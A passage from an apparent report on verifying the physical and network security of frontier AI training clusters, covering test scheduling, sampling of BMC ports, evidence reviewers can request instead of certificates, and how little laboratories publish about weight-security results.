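Before the first training run, the operator can run tests 1 to 4, 7 and 8 on the whole cluster without interrupting a job. The reviewer should insist on this, because the opportunity won't return for months. In test 2, for example, a rogue subnet manager that succeeded during training could halt 16,128 GPUs, whereas before training it would only reveal a mistake.

Once training starts, the choice depends on what happens if the defence fails. The operator loses a dummy file if it fails in test 8, but a failure in test 9 could ruin a rack. That is a reason to start test 9 at low power, even on a test rack, and to keep a manual switch within reach.

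The test rack needs its own fabric switches and subnet manager, with no connection to the live fabric. At $3 per GPU-hour, keeping one rack of 72 GPUs for testing costs about $1.9 million a year. The operator can also use it to try out firmware updates. But test results from this rack are useful evidence about the other 223 only if they have the same firmware and settings, so the operator has to check regularly that they match.

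For test 1, a technician can plug a small test device into the BMC's network port, which doesn't disturb the training job. Testing all 12,096 ports this way at five minutes each would take 1,008 hours. A random sample is more practical. If 1% of the ports lack the right rule, the chance that a sample of *n* ports misses all of them is about:

0.99^*n*

Testing 299 ports would take about 25 hours and leave less than a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% or more of ports.

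Sampling is much less effective against a deliberate attacker. If someone has tampered with ten of the 16,128 GPUs, a random sample of 300 would miss all ten about 83% of the time. For firmware, the operator should use sampling to confirm that the checks work, then run them on every device.

The tests also need repeating. The devices that check the management switches' port rules every night already cover test 1. Tests 2, 5 and 10 should follow any major firmware change, and the others should run perhaps twice a year.

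### What to ask for instead of a certificate

An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working process for managing security risks within a scope it chose, which might include its offices but not the training cluster. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion of the controls a company describes, either on one date or over a period of months. Both are useful, but neither shows whether one baseboard management controller (BMC) can reach another.

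Guo and Tomlinson also criticize audits that rely on a snapshot, because an AI data centre changes too quickly. They recommend "verification-by-design", in which the operator builds testing and monitoring into the data centre from the start and can show the results continuously. This would suit test 1, which already produces nightly results. The results should go straight to the protected log store, or an intruder could keep reporting passes.

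A customer, investor or government reviewer could ask for:

- the original log of each test, with the time, the devices' serial numbers and their firmware versions
- every failure, what staff changed afterwards and the result of the repeat test
- the list of equipment that nobody tested, with the reason
- the names of the people who ran the tests and whom they work for
- permission to choose 20 devices at random and watch staff repeat a test on them.

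The list of failures is probably the most revealing item. If a company reports that a new cluster with more than 17,000 devices passed ten tests at the first attempt, the tests were probably too easy. The last item takes an afternoon and is the hardest to fake.

The operator can fairly object that these records would help an attacker by showing which equipment has not been tested. Reviewers can read the records on site and take away only a summary, though this limits the time they have to find mistakes.

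### What laboratories publish

Laboratories publish commitments more often than results. A 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies dealt with the security of model weights. These policies usually specify what protection a model of a given capability should have, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the company has provided it.

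Anthropic's ASL-3 report is more specific, and a reviewer could turn most of the controls it names into tests. The outbound limit is harder to test because the report gives no figure for it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is easier to check because a reviewer can see from the logs whether the pauses happened.

Outside estimates, such as the one in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, are no substitute. The same essay describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used access meant for a contractor to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The group reportedly gained use of the model, which is different from stealing its weights. None of the ten tests above would have caught the problem, because they cover the cluster, and a contractor's login can expose the finished model elsewhere.

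No frontier laboratory seems to have published results from tests like these. Some secrecy makes sense, because a thief who knows the exact bandwidth limit can work out how long to stay hidden. But a laboratory could safely report, for example, that an outside team tried 300 randomly chosen BMC ports in March and that two of them could reach another BMC until staff fixed the rule. Readers would learn more about the cluster from that report than from a claim to have reached SL3.
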